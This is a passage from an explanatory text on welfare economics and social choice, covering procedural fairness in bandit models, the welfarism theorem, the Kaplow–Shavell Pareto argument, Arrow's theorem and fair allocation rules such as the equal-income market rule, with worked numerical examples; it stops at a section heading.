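People can also object to how a decision was made. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) repeats a story from the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler about a woman who went to court over a traffic ticket. The court dismissed the case, the best result she could have had, but she left angry because the judge had never heard her evidence.

Caiata and colleagues try to define equal voice precisely in a *multi-agent bandit*, a model in which someone repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and each choice gives every person some reward. A policy sets the probability of choosing each arm, and a person's utility is their expected reward. With N people, they call a policy procedurally fair if one can divide the total probability into N equal shares, one per person, so that each share goes entirely to that person's favourite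 arm or arms.

They illustrate this with two children who both like the front seat of a car best, then the back right, then the back left. Suppose these seats are worth 2, 1 and 0 to each child. If one child always sits in the back right while the other alternates between the front and the back left, each averages 1. Each also averages 1 if both alternate between the front and the back left. The utility vectors are the same, but under the first arrangement one child never gets the front seat, and only the second is procedurally fair.

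Equal voice can conflict with equalizing utilities and with maximizing their total. Suppose there are three people and two arms. The first two people each get a utility of 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and the third person gets the reverse. Equal voice means choosing the first arm two thirds of the time, which gives expected utilities of ⅔, ⅔ and ⅓. Equalizing utilities means choosing each arm half the time, which gives everyone ½. Maximizing the total means always choosing the first arm, which leaves the third person with nothing. Caiata and colleagues prove that in some cases no policy can combine equal voice with the greatest possible equality, or with the greatest possible total.

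They also compared policies in 7,776 artificial cases with two to ten people and two to ten arms. Each row below gives the average scores of policies that maximize one aim, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Policy maximizes | Equal voice | Equality | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Equality | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Total utility | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
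| Nash welfare | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Equal voice reduced total utility by only 3 per cent on average, while the other policies reduced equal voice by much more. The conflict between total utility and equal voice grew as people disagreed more. In a further test with the rankings of 50 real voters over four options, equal voice reduced total utility by 10 per cent, while maximizing the total gave an equal-voice score of just 0.38. These figures depend partly on the rewards the researchers chose for each rank. The equality scores are also less impressive than they look because they are calculated from squared gaps between people. Where perfect equality is possible, a typical gap of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 still scores 0.98.

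Averages also hide some large losses. In one of the paper's examples, the first person gets 1 from the first arm and 0.99 from the second, while the second person gets 0 and 1. Maximizing Nash welfare means always choosing the second arm, which gives them 0.99 and 1. Equal voice means choosing each arm half the time, which gives them 0.995 and 0.5. The second person loses half their utility so that the first can gain 0.005. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they consider representation valuable in itself. Readers who disagree will probably take the example as an argument for compromise.

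The definition also may not capture what upset the woman in court, because it covers people's influence over the decision but not whether they are heard. The algorithm in the paper works out people's favourite arms from the rewards it observes, so it could satisfy the definition without asking anyone anything.

### What a broader definition of utility costs

One can always preserve welfarism by including whatever matters in the utility numbers. No example in this section then violates its formal condition, but the numbers become harder to determine and less useful as a guide.

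Manski proves that people's everyday choices may not reveal how much they care about fairness. If a person's choice is too small to affect the overall distribution, and their dislike of inequality doesn't change which option they find best for themselves, they will choose exactly as a selfish person would. He therefore suggests surveying people about hypothetical choices.

Broad utilities can also support surprising policies. In one of Manski's models, a planner can offer a useful option to only part of a population, choosing the recipients at random. Suppose access raises each recipient's utility by 1 on average, and unequal access lowers everyone's utility by 2φ(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction with access. If there is enough for 40 per cent of people, offering it to all 40 per cent adds 0.4 per head through access but subtracts 0.48 through inequality, so a utilitarian does best by offering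 it to nobody. If there is enough for 60 per cent, the gain is 0.6 and the loss is still 0.48, so the planner should offer it to as many people as possible.

That is a good reason to withhold a medicine only if the dislike deserves to count. Manski quotes Fleurbaey, who writes that economists usually ignore altruism and jealousy so that people's shares don't depend on how much goodwill or ill will happens to exist in the population. Manski interprets this as a way to simplify the analysis, but it reads more like a moral reason. He also acknowledges that some people may want more inequality or favour discrimination, and his proposal gives no principled way to exclude their wishes.

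The alternative is to keep rights and fairness outside utility and weigh them against it, but a fixed weight for rights requires a fixed unit of utility. Suppose violating a right counts as a loss of 3, and a policy that violates one raises total utility by 2. The policy then fails. If we measure everyone's utility in units half as large, the gain becomes 4 and the policy passes, although every comparison between people's levels and gains stays the same. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, proves more generally that, even without the Pareto principle, a ranking can't combine utility with other information unless people's utility levels are comparable, and that if only levels are comparable, it can't give separate considerations independent weights. He is more hopeful when richer comparisons are meaningful but unavailable, because we can then try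 to estimate them from other facts, such as people's incomes.

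## The theorem that only utilities count, and the Pareto argument for it

A theorem from the 1970s derives welfarism, the view that only utilities count, from conditions that many economists accept for other reasons. This suggests that ignoring everything except utilities isn't an arbitrary decision. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, law and economics scholars at Harvard, later argued that anyone who gives weight to fairness must sometimes recommend what is worse for everybody.

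### Three conditions that lead to welfarism

The theorem is about methods that take a profile of utility functions and produce a social ordering of the outcomes. There must be at least three outcomes, and the method must satisfy three conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method produces a social ordering for every possible profile, so any outcome can have any utility vector.
- *Pareto indifference*: outcomes with the same utility vector tie.
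- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if two profiles give everyone the same utilities at x and the same utilities at y, the method ranks x and y the same way for both.

Any method that satisfies all three is welfarist, meaning that it applies the same ordering of utility vectors to every profile. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (Hammond, 1996) credits the result to Sen and to *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977).

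Independence is probably the least familiar condition. d'Aspremont and Gevers defend it by analogy with individual choice, where a person's opinion of options outside the set they are ranking shouldn't affect the ranking. The Borda rule for elections violates independence. It gives each voter's lowest option no points, the next one point, and so on, so the difference in points between x and y depends on how many other options voters place between them.

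### The proof

Suppose outcomes x and y are two different ways of dividing some household goods between Ann and Bob, and outcomes a and b are two different ways of dividing their medical care. In a first profile, x has the utility vector (4, 3) and y has (6, 2). In a second profile, where Ann and Bob have quite different tastes, a has (4, 3) and b has (6, 2). We want to show that the method must rank x against y in the first profile exactly as it ranks a against b in the second.

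The trick is to build a third profile that connects them.

| Profile | x | y | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 3) | (6, 2) | anything | anything |
| Connecting | (4, 3) | (6, 2) | (4, 3) | (6, 2) |
| Second | anything | anything | (4, 3) | (6, 2) |

1. By unrestricted domain, the method also produces an ordering for the connecting profile, even if no real person would ever have such tastes.
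2. The first and connecting profiles agree about x and y. By independence, the method ranks x and y the same way in both.
3. In the connecting profile, everyone is as well off in x as in a, and as well off in y as in b. By Pareto indifference, x ties with a and y ties with b. Since the ranking is consistent, x is better than y exactly when a is better than b.
4. The connecting and second profiles agree about a and b, so by independence the method ranks a and b the same way in both.

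The same steps work for any other pair of vectors, so we can rank the vectors themselves. We put (4, 3) above (6, 2) if the method ever ranks an outcome with the first vector above an outcome with the second. The proof guarantees that the answer is the same whichever outcomes and profile we use. The ranking is complete because any two vectors can occur together in some profile, and it is consistent because any three can occur together.

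If the two pairs of outcomes overlap, the proof needs extra steps. The awkward case is a single pair, x and y, whose utilities are swapped in the second profile. To make the swap, d’Aspremont and Gevers use a third outcome, z, to hold one outcome's utilities temporarily.

| Profile | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 3) | (6, 2) | anything |
| Step 1 | (4, 3) | (6, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Step 2 | (6, 2) | (6, 2) | (4, 3) |
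| Step 3 | (6, 2) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Second | (6, 2) | (4, 3) | anything |

In step 1, z ties with x, so z compares with y as x did. In step 2, x ties with y, so z compares with x as it did with y. In step 3, y ties with z, so y compares with x as x originally compared with y. Independence preserves the ranking from each line to the next.

This requires more than two outcomes, and with only two the theorem fails. For example, a method could favor the status quo unless the alternative raises total utility by at least 1, and declare a tie when the two utility vectors are identical. This method satisfies all three conditions, but it isn't welfarist, because its ranking depends on which outcome is the status quo.

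The theorem doesn't determine which ordering of utility vectors to use. d'Aspremont and Gevers add the condition that the ranking stays the same if people exchange utility functions, and they use a stronger Pareto condition, on which an outcome is also better if somebody gains and nobody loses. If gains are comparable between people but levels aren't, the only method that meets these conditions is to maximize the sum of utilities. If levels are comparable but gains aren't, they need two further conditions to reach leximin: people who are indifferent between all the outcomes must have no influence, and the method must not be the reverse of leximin, which favours the best-off. The argument has already excluded envy by this point, and the choice between utilitarianism and leximin depends on which comparisons of utility are possible.

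### Applying the conditions to X and Y

Allocations X and Y both give three people the utilities (4, 8, 8), but person 1 envies person 2 in Y and envies nobody in X. Pareto indifference requires X and Y to be equally good. Anyone who thinks X is better because it contains no envy therefore has to reject Pareto indifference, and this conflict doesn't depend on the theorem.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, argue for keeping welfarism. They start from the principle of minimal individual goodness, which says that if one outcome is better than another, it must be better for at least one person. Without this principle, they argue, we risk recommending empty gestures that benefit nobody and may do harm. Neither X nor Y is better for anybody, so neither can be better overall. If the ranking is complete, they must tie.

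I can hardly imagine a plainer case for welfarism, but someone who thinks Y is unfair is unlikely to accept its starting point.

The Pareto argument takes "better" to mean "better for someone", but the complaint about Y is that it treats person 1 worse than it could. Moving from Y to X also makes nobody worse off. The harm that Blackorby and colleagues warn of arises only when a ranking gives up some well-being for fairness.

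Independence also rules out using envy to rank X and Y, because it prevents a method from using utilities at any third allocation. In Y, person 1 values person 2's bundle, p and q, at 7, but that is her utility after a swap, which is a third allocation. Suppose she valued p at 2 and q at 1, instead of 4 and 3. She has neither good in X or Y, so both utility vectors stay at (4, 8, 8), but she now values person 2's bundle in Y at only 3 and envies nobody. A method that ranks X above Y when Y contains envy, and ties them when it doesn't, would change its ranking even though no utility in X or Y has changed, which breaks independence.

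The usual defence of independence is that, when choosing between two options, it is reasonable to ignore a third that nobody is considering. That is true, but it doesn't fit the no-envy test very well, because the test uses the swap to find out how person 1 thinks her share compares with person 2's, not as a rival option.

Unrestricted domain also allows a person's utility to depend on more than her own bundle. Person 1 has g and nothing else in both X and Y, so if she cares only about her own bundle, her utility must be the same in both. But the domain includes profiles in which her utility is 4 in X and 9 in Y, and others in which everyone is best off with nothing. In such profiles, the value she puts on person 2's bundle may not be well defined, since it can depend on who has everything else. In the theorem, X and Y are labels that can be assigned any utilities, and the proof doesn't use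 the fact that they consist of bundles.

Restricting the domain to people who care only about their own bundles does little to avoid the theorem. It rules out some connecting profiles, because two outcomes that give person 1 the same bundle must then give her the same utility. But *Multi-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2004) cites several versions of the theorem for restricted domains, and Pareto indifference makes X and Y equally good on any domain that includes the original profile.

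### Letting other facts vary

The standard theorem varies utilities and holds everything else fixed. Blackorby and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to see how a method uses other facts, so they give each outcome a description as well as a utility vector. The description can include facts about society, such as whether the press is free, and facts about individuals, such as how long they live, whether they work hard and whether they like classical music.

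Independence becomes weaker in this setting. The ranking of x and y may depend on the descriptions of those two outcomes as well as their utilities, so a method can satisfy independence and still take into account whether an outcome includes a free press. Unrestricted domain becomes stronger, because any description can now be paired with any utilities.

The method must still be welfarist. Suppose x has a free press and utilities (4, 3), y has censorship and utilities (6, 2), and the method ranks x higher. Suppose also that there is an outcome z with censorship and (4, 3), and an outcome w with a free press and (6, 2). By Pareto indifference, x ties with z and y ties with w, so z must rank above w, even though w is the one with the free press. Now suppose a second profile in which z and w are unchanged, and x and y keep their utilities but exchange descriptions, so that x has censorship and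 y has a free press. By independence, z still ranks above w, and by Pareto indifference, x still ranks above y, so exchanging the free press and censorship has not changed the ranking.

This depends on the descriptions varying freely. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with four outcomes and just two possible lists of descriptions, which differ in whether person 1 is fat or thin. Person 1 is fat in the first and last outcomes on one list, and in the middle two on the other. Every outcome's description therefore changes between the lists, so independence doesn't require the rankings under the two lists to agree. A method can then add up utilities under one list and add the higher utility to three times the lower under the other. The sum ranks (6, 2) above (4, 3), by 8 to 7, while the second formula ranks (4, 3) higher, by 13 to 12. Pareto indifference and independence both hold, but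 no single ordering of utility vectors matches the rankings under both lists.

Welfarism also doesn't guarantee impartiality. A rule that counts person 1's utility twice is welfarist, and if descriptions never change, someone could defend it by saying that person 1 works hard in every outcome. Blackorby and colleagues require the ranking to stay the same when people exchange both their utility functions and their personal characteristics. This condition alone lets hard work count, but together with the other conditions it makes (4, 3) and (3, 4) equally good no matter who works hard.

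They conclude that a method which uses non-utility facts must violate either Pareto indifference or independence, and that violating independence makes it inconsistent across profiles. That criticism is fair for a method that changes its ranking when nothing relevant has changed, but less so for no-envy, which applies the same test every time and changes its result only when people's opinions of each other's bundles change. Including those opinions in the descriptions might satisfy independence, but Blackorby and colleagues object that preferences are evidence of well-being, so they can't vary independently of it. Even if they could, Pareto indifference would make them irrelevant, just as it did with the press.

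### Why giving up Pareto may not be enough

Someone who cares about freedom or fairness might respond by giving up the Pareto conditions. Roberts's earlier result is that this still leaves little room for combining utility with other values, because of the limits on what utility numbers can measure. He keeps unrestricted domain and independence, and requires that higher utility never count against an outcome. If the numbers record only the order of each person's preferences, and no one person's preferences always decide the ranking of outcomes, the ranking must ignore utilities altogether.

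To see why, suppose there is only one person, and that x gives her more freedom while y gives her higher utility. Weighing the freedom against the utility requires knowing how large the utility gain is. But if the zero and the unit of her scale are arbitrary, a rise from 4 to 6 could equally be written as a rise from 4 to 400. Comparing the gain with her utility at a third outcome would help, but independence rules that out. So the ranking of x and y must depend either on her preference alone or on freedom alone.

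When there are several people and both their utility levels and their gains can be compared, Roberts finds that non-utility facts can play a slightly larger role. In his utilitarian example, they can change the weights in a weighted average of utilities. Suppose two people's weights are ½ and ½ in free outcomes and ¼ and ¾ in coercive ones. With utilities of (6, 2), a free outcome scores 4 and a coercive one scores 3. At (4, 4), both score 4. At (2, 6), the free outcome scores 4 and the coercive one scores 5, which is a strange result if the weights are supposed to express a dislike of coercion.

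If gains are comparable but levels aren't, even that is impossible. Adding 12 to all of person 1's utilities leaves every gain unchanged, but it raises the scores of free outcomes by 6 and those of coercive outcomes by only 3, which can reverse the ranking. So the weights must be the same in both kinds of outcome. If levels are comparable but gains aren't, one can judge coercive outcomes by the worst-off person and free ones by the person in the middle. That favours freedom, though only when people's utilities are unequal.

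No-envy, which needs only the order in which each person ranks the bundles, avoids these difficulties at the price of violating independence.

### When there is only one profile

A government usually faces only one profile, that of the people it governs. With the profile fixed, Pareto indifference produces a kind of welfarism without independence or unrestricted domain. Outcomes with the same utility vector tie, so we can rank the vectors instead of the outcomes.

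This *single-profile* welfarism is much weaker than the *multi-profile* welfarism of the theorem. Blackorby and colleagues note that if no two outcomes have the same utility vector, Pareto indifference has no effect, and a ranking based entirely on non-utility facts counts as welfarist. Among the eight ways of dividing the bicycle, the guitar and the radio, only two have the same vector. Pareto indifference requires those two to tie but lets us rank the other vectors in any order and for any reason.

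Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, work with a single profile. They rely on weak Pareto, which is harder to reject than Pareto indifference because it applies only when everyone is strictly better off. They also assume that there is some good, say honey, that everyone wants more of and that comes in any quantity. The ranking must be *continuous* in this good, so that if one outcome is better than another, a small enough change in the amount of honey won't reverse the order.

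Applied to X and Y, their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a ranking puts X above Y because Y contains envy.
2. Add a little honey for each person to Y, and call the result Y⁺. Everyone is better off in Y⁺ than in Y. Since everyone is equally well off in X and Y, everyone is also better off in Y⁺ than in X.
3. By continuity, if the amount of honey is small enough, the ranking still puts X above Y⁺.
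4. By weak Pareto, Y⁺ must be above X, which is a contradiction.

Suppose, for example, that we score allocations by total utility and deduct 2 points if anybody envies anybody. X scores 20 and Y scores 18. Adding honey worth 0.1 to each person turns Y into Y⁺, which has utilities (4.1, 8.1, 8.1) and scores 18.3. Person 1 still envies person 2, so X still scores higher, although all three people prefer Y⁺ to X. A smaller deduction doesn't solve the problem. With a deduction of 0.03, the same thing happens if the honey is worth 0.005 to each person.

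The argument works for any two outcomes that have the same utility vector but different places in the ranking. Given continuity, weak Pareto therefore implies Pareto indifference, which implies single-profile welfarism. The argument is more troubling than the objection about empty gestures because, although preferring X to Y harms nobody, a continuous ranking that does so will also prefer X to something that everyone likes better.

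### How much the argument rules out

In a reply to critics, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) apply their conclusion to many principles, including rewarding merit, making the punishment fit the crime, taxing similar people similarly, and judging policies by people's capabilities instead of their utilities. They report that the economist Kotaro Suzumura said their earlier article posed a "devastating question" about all non-welfarist values.

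One way to avoid the conclusion is to give up continuity. Suppose we rank allocations by total utility and use no-envy only to break ties. X then ranks above Y but below Y⁺, however little honey Y⁺ contains. The ranking is complete and consistent, and it satisfies weak Pareto because total utility rises whenever everyone gains. But the smallest gain in total utility outweighs any amount of envy, so a person who would give up even a spoonful of honey for fairness can't accept this ranking.

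The legal scholar Howard Chang objected to continuity with examples that also apply several criteria in turn. A similar limit appears when the profile can vary. In a 1980 theorem that uses weak Pareto instead of Pareto indifference, Roberts found that there is a function of utilities such that an outcome with a higher value is always ranked higher, though outcomes with equal values need not tie. Hammond found a two-person counterexample, in which the ranking of utility vectors jumps at one point. He repaired the theorem with a different continuity condition, so under the revised conditions non-utility facts can at most break ties.

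Another dispute is about what welfarism means. Chang's *The possibility of a fair Paretian* uses the term in its usual social choice sense, in which a ranking is welfarist if it uses only the utilities at the outcomes it compares. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), commenting on the 2001 article, accept the result for a single profile but point out that multi-profile welfarism also requires the same ordering of utility vectors in every profile. One can accept weak Pareto without accepting that requirement.

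A method could maximize total utility in societies where everyone has the same tastes and the minimum utility in all others. Within any one society, its ranking depends only on utilities and never goes against a unanimous preference. But the ordering of utility vectors it uses depends on people's tastes, so it breaks independence and isn't welfarist in the multi-profile sense. This method has little to recommend it, but Fleurbaey and colleagues offer one based on principles of fairness, and the orderings that economists build from people's indifference curves also depend on tastes in this way.

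Kaplow and Shavell agree with the point but call it irrelevant to their purpose. Someone who thinks punishments should fit crimes would distinguish between a legal system where they always do and one where they never do, even if utilities were identical in both. Letting the ordering of utilities vary from one society to another wouldn't satisfy that person. Kaplow and Shavell add that the assumptions needed to extend their result across societies are compelling anyway.

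They seem right about no-envy as a direct test of allocations, because ranking X above Y already violates single-profile welfarism. Their case is weaker against theories that use facts about preferences to decide how to measure and compare people's positions. Such a theory can rank X and Y equally in this profile and still use information that multi-profile welfarism excludes.

Giving up continuity also doesn't protect every fairness principle. Suppose Ann's utility is three times her loaves of bread plus her cheeses, while Bob's is his loaves plus three times his cheeses. Compare two allocations:

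| | Ann | Bob | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 loaves, 1 cheese | 1 loaf, 10 cheeses | (31, 31) |
| Second | 2 loaves, 11 cheeses | 11 loaves, 2 cheeses | (17, 17) |

If we ignore who has which bundle, the second allocation looks better, because each of its bundles contains more bread and more cheese than one of the bundles in the first. But Ann and Bob both prefer the first. Brun and Tungodden showed in 2004 that, under standard assumptions about preferences, this kind of conflict arises whenever people's tastes differ. The contradiction needs only two outcomes and does not depend on continuity. No-envy and Pareto give the same ranking here, since Ann and Bob envy each other in the second allocation but not in the first.

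### Efficiency first or no-envy first

When efficiency and no-envy conflict, one remedy is to give one of them priority. Suzumura and the economist Koichi Tadenuma studied rankings that do this. In an *efficiency-first* ranking, one allocation is better than another if everyone prefers it. If people disagree, an envy-free allocation is better than one with envy.

This can go in a circle, even though it sounds sensible. Let Z be the allocation that results from X if person 2 gives p to person 1. Nobody envies anybody in Z either, because person 2 values all three bundles at 4. Suppose we add four jars of honey to each allocation, each worth 1 to whoever has it, and share them so that one person gets two.

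| Allocation | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Utilities | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | g | p, r | q, s | (4, 8, 8) | none |
| X⁺ | g, 1 jar | p, r, 2 jars | q, s, 1 jar | (5, 10, 9) | person 1 envies person 2 |
| Z | g, p | r | q, s | (8, 4, 8) | none |
| Z⁺ | g, p, 2 jars | r, 1 jar | q, s, 1 jar | (10, 5, 9) | person 2 envies person 1 |

Everyone prefers X⁺ to X, so X⁺ is better. Person 2 prefers X to Z⁺, but person 1 prefers Z⁺ to X. Because they disagree, the envy-free allocation, X, is better. Everyone prefers Z⁺ to Z, so Z⁺ is better. People disagree about Z and X⁺, so the envy-free allocation, Z, is better. Each of the four allocations is therefore worse than another, so the ranking can't identify a best one.

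An *equity-first* ranking puts every envy-free allocation above every allocation with envy, and uses unanimous preference only to compare allocations within each group. This ranking has no cycles, though it leaves some pairs unranked, such as X and Z. But it puts X above X⁺, even though everyone prefers X⁺. It even ranks throwing everything away above Y, because there is no envy when nobody has anything.

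Ranking by total utility first, with no-envy as a tie-breaker, avoids both problems. X⁺ and Z⁺ tie at 24, above X and Z at 20. But this ranking involves comparing one person's gains with another's, which neither efficiency nor no-envy requires.

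## Ranking allocations by preferences instead of utility levels

Efficiency and no-envy both depend only on which bundles people prefer, but simple attempts to rank allocations by these criteria produce cycles or place an allocation above one that everyone prefers. Arrow's theorem seems to explain the difficulty, because it implies that no reasonable ranking can come from preferences alone if certain information about them is excluded. Economists have found fair ways to divide goods without comparing people's utilities, and some of these extend to complete rankings, which avoid Arrow's conclusion by using that information.

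### Arrow's impossibility theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a method that would turn any list of individual preferences into a social ordering. He wanted the method to satisfy weak Pareto and to have no dictator, meaning nobody whose strict preferences always decide the ranking. He also required a stricter form of independence of irrelevant alternatives than the welfarism theorem does. Under this form, the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on how each person orders those two, not on anyone's utility levels. Arrow proved that with three or more outcomes, no method satisfies all these conditions.

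In *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) illustrate the problem with a short argument about two people, Ann and Bob. The argument assumes *neutrality*, which requires society to rank x and y the same way as z and w if Ann and Bob each do.

1. Consider all the changes from some starting point that Ann likes and Bob dislikes. By neutrality, they are all improvements, all deteriorations, or all ties.
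2. They can't all be ties. Two of the resulting outcomes may differ in a way that both people care about, so that both prefer one to the other. If both outcomes tied with the starting point, they would tie with each other, which violates weak Pareto.
3. If the changes are all improvements, neutrality implies that Ann gets her way in every conflict, and she is a dictator. If they are all deteriorations, Bob is.

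Arrow didn't assume neutrality, but his proof derives something very like it along the way.

Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson had already developed a theory of social orderings based on preferences. In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, proved versions of Arrow's theorem that assume neutrality directly. They concluded that such an ordering must either compare people's utilities or be dictatorial. Samuelson replied that neutrality was a gratuitous assumption. As Piacquadio (2016) recounts in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, he gave the example of dividing 100 chocolates between two people. Moving one chocolate from Bob to Ann pleases her and displeases him whether she has none or 99, so neutrality requires the same verdict in both cases, which anyone who cares about equality will reject.

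Most economists thought Samuelson had lost the argument. Fleurbaey and Mongin criticize parts of his case but agree with his conclusion, and they point to a rule from the theory of fair allocation that comes close to what he had in mind.

### Two ways to divide apples and bananas

Suppose Ann and Bob have ten apples and ten bananas, which they can cut into pieces. Ann's utility is 2a + b and Bob's is a + 2b, where a and b are the numbers of apples and bananas each person gets.

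The *equal-income market rule* starts by giving everyone an equal share of everything, here five apples and five bananas. People then trade at prices where the amounts they want to buy match the amounts available. If an apple and a banana each cost 1, each share is worth 10. Ann gets more for her money from apples and buys ten of them, while Bob buys ten bananas, which uses up all the fruit. We call this allocation V.

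V is envy-free because both people had the same amount to spend. Anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it.

It is also efficient. Suppose another allocation were better for Ann and no worse for Bob. Ann's new bundle would have to cost more than 10, or she would have bought it. Bob's would have to cost at least 10, because otherwise he could have bought it, spent the change on more fruit, and been better off. Together the new bundles would cost more than 20, but all the fruit is worth only 20. The same argument works for any number of people and goods.

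Suitable prices exist under standard assumptions, the main one being that people like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either. Thomson also describes Varian's result that in very large populations, if tastes are smooth and varied enough, the efficient envy-free allocations are approximately the ones this rule selects.

The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler published the other rule in 1978. The *Pazner–Schmeidler rule* selects the efficient allocations in which each person is indifferent between their own bundle and a fraction of the total resources, where the fraction is the same for everyone. Ann values all the fruit at 30 and her ten apples in V at 20, so she is indifferent between the apples and two thirds of all the fruit. Bob is also indifferent between his ten bananas and two thirds of all the fruit, so the rule selects V.

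Some critics object to judging an allocation by comparing it with something impossible, since two people can't both have two thirds of everything. Thomson replies that other theories also use hypothetical situations in this way. The comparison still guarantees that, in an efficient allocation, nobody does worse than they would with an equal share of the goods. If there are n people and the common fraction were below 1/n, everyone would prefer an equal share, so the allocation wouldn't be efficient.

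The rule is a special case of *egalitarian-equivalence*, which requires everyone to be indifferent between their own bundle and some common reference bundle. The reference bundle can contain goods in any proportions, which makes the general version very permissive. Thomson notes that an efficient allocation can give one person everything and still satisfy it.

The market rule and the Pazner–Schmeidler rule select different allocations if Bob has no use for apples and his utility is 2b. He still buys ten bananas on the market, so the market rule still selects V. But ten bananas are now as good to him as all the fruit, so his fraction is 1 while Ann's is still two thirds. The Pazner–Schmeidler rule moves 2.5 bananas from Bob to Ann, which gives allocation W, where Ann has ten apples and 2.5 bananas and Bob has 7.5 bananas. Each is indifferent between their bundle and three quarters of everything.

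### How these rules avoid Arrow's conclusion

Economists have usually said that fair allocation theory succeeded because it only selects some good outcomes, whereas Arrow wanted to rank all of them. Varian gave this explanation in 1974, and Kolm later asked why anyone would want to know the 193rd best alternative.

Fleurbaey and colleagues find the explanation incomplete. A rule that selects some allocations also ranks them all, with the selected ones tied at the top and the rest tied at the bottom. This social ordering is crude but complete and consistent, so the rule must violate one of Arrow's other conditions.

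Of Arrow's conditions, the important one that this ranking violates is independence. It also violates weak Pareto, because it ranks all rejected allocations equally even though some are better for everyone than others. However, weak Pareto can be replaced by the weaker requirement that the selected allocations be efficient. The ranking does satisfy the ban on dictators, because its two levels are too few to match anyone's detailed preferences.

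For example, with Bob's original utility function, the Pazner–Schmeidler rule selects V and rejects W. When Bob has no use for apples, it selects W and rejects V. But in both cases Ann prefers W, where she has more bananas, and Bob prefers V, where he has more, so Arrow's independence requires the same ranking of V and W both times.

The market rule violates independence too. If Ann's utility were a + 2b and Bob's were a + 3b, an apple would cost half as much as a banana. The rule would then select W instead of V, even though Ann would still prefer W and Bob would still prefer V.

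### How much information the rules need

Fleurbaey and colleagues then ask how much extra information about preferences a rule requires. They assume that people care only about their own bundles and want more of every good.

Under Arrow's independence in full, a rule may use only people's preferences between the two allocations it compares, so its selection can't depend on preferences at all. Suppose one allocation gives Ann everything. Whatever people's tastes, Ann prefers it to any allocation that gives her less, and nobody else can prefer it to one that gives them something. The rule must therefore always rank this allocation the same way against any other. If the rule selects it, the rule must reject the same allocations for all tastes. If the rule rejects it, the rule must select the same allocations for all tastes.

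Suppose the rule must also select only efficient allocations. If two people each have some of the goods, then for some tastes both would gain by trading. A fixed selection can therefore be efficient for all tastes only if one person gets everything. Anonymity, the condition that swapping people's preferences swaps their places in the ranking, then requires the rule to treat all allocations that give one person everything as equally good. If the rule must instead pick a single allocation, or several that everyone finds equally good, the same person gets everything whatever people's tastes are.

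A person's *marginal rate of substitution* is the rate at which they would just be willing to exchange a little of one good for another. If the rule may also use these rates at the allocations it compares, the market rule becomes possible. An allocation qualifies if some set of prices fits everyone's rates and makes all the bundles cost the same. In V, Ann would give up to two bananas for an apple and Bob would give up to two apples for a banana, so equal prices for apples and bananas fit both their rates.

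However, the market rule can select several allocations that people are not indifferent between. No rule that uses only this information can avoid that if it also selects efficient allocations and treats people with identical tastes equally well. Suppose such a rule selects an allocation, and replace everyone's preferences with identical ones that have that allocation's rates at every bundle. The information the rule uses hasn't changed, so it still selects the allocation. Since everyone now has the same tastes, their bundles must be equally good by those tastes, which means they cost the same at the corresponding prices. The market rule would therefore select this allocation too. Fleurbaey and colleagues use this argument to show that, for a large class of preferences, the rule has to be the market rule.

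**Indifference curves.** A person's *indifference curve* through a bundle consists of all the bundles they like equally well. The Pazner–Schmeidler rule becomes possible if the rule may use the parts of these curves that lie within the available resources, and the allocations it selects are always equally good for everyone. To find Ann's fraction, one follows her indifference curve to a bundle that contains the same fraction of every good.

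### Ranking all the allocations

A rule that only separates the best allocations from the rest is of little use to a government that can't reach any of the best ones. This can happen when a reform has to start from the status quo, or when taxes are the only available tool. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, give this limitation as a reason for constructing full rankings.

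The *Pazner–Schmeidler ordering* ranks allocations by the smallest fraction anyone has. With the original utilities, Ann's fraction is (2a + b)/30 and Bob's is (a + 2b)/30, since each values all the fruit at 30.

| Allocation | Ann | Bob | Ann's fraction | Bob's fraction | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 apples | 10 bananas | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| W | 10 apples, 2.5 bananas | 7.5 bananas | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
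| Equal shares | 5 apples, 5 bananas | 5 apples, 5 bananas | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

V is best. W ties with equal shares, even though Ann is better off in W and Bob is just as well off. Fleurbaey and Maniquet break such ties with leximin, which ranks W above equal shares.

Rescaling utilities changes none of this. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 10, her bundle in V is worth 200 instead of 20, but all the fruit is worth 300 instead of 30, so her fraction is still two thirds. The sum of utilities, however, rises from 40 to 220 in V and from 37.5 to 240 in W, which reverses the ranking. The fractions also stay the same under changes that aren't simple multiplications. If we square Bob's utilities, his bundle in W is worth a quarter as much as all the fruit, but he is still indifferent between that bundle and half of all the fruit, so his fraction is still one half.

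Whether this is an advantage depends on why one ignores utility levels. In *On the informational basis of social choice*, Fleurbaey (2003) warns against ignoring them just because data is missing. He argues that a utilitarian who can't measure gains in utility should try to measure them rather than switch to a principle that needs less data. The better reason is the moral view that society should respect people's preferences but leave them responsible for how much satisfaction they get. This reason is weaker when low satisfaction results from causes such as illness, for which people may not be responsible.

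### Why a full ranking needs more information

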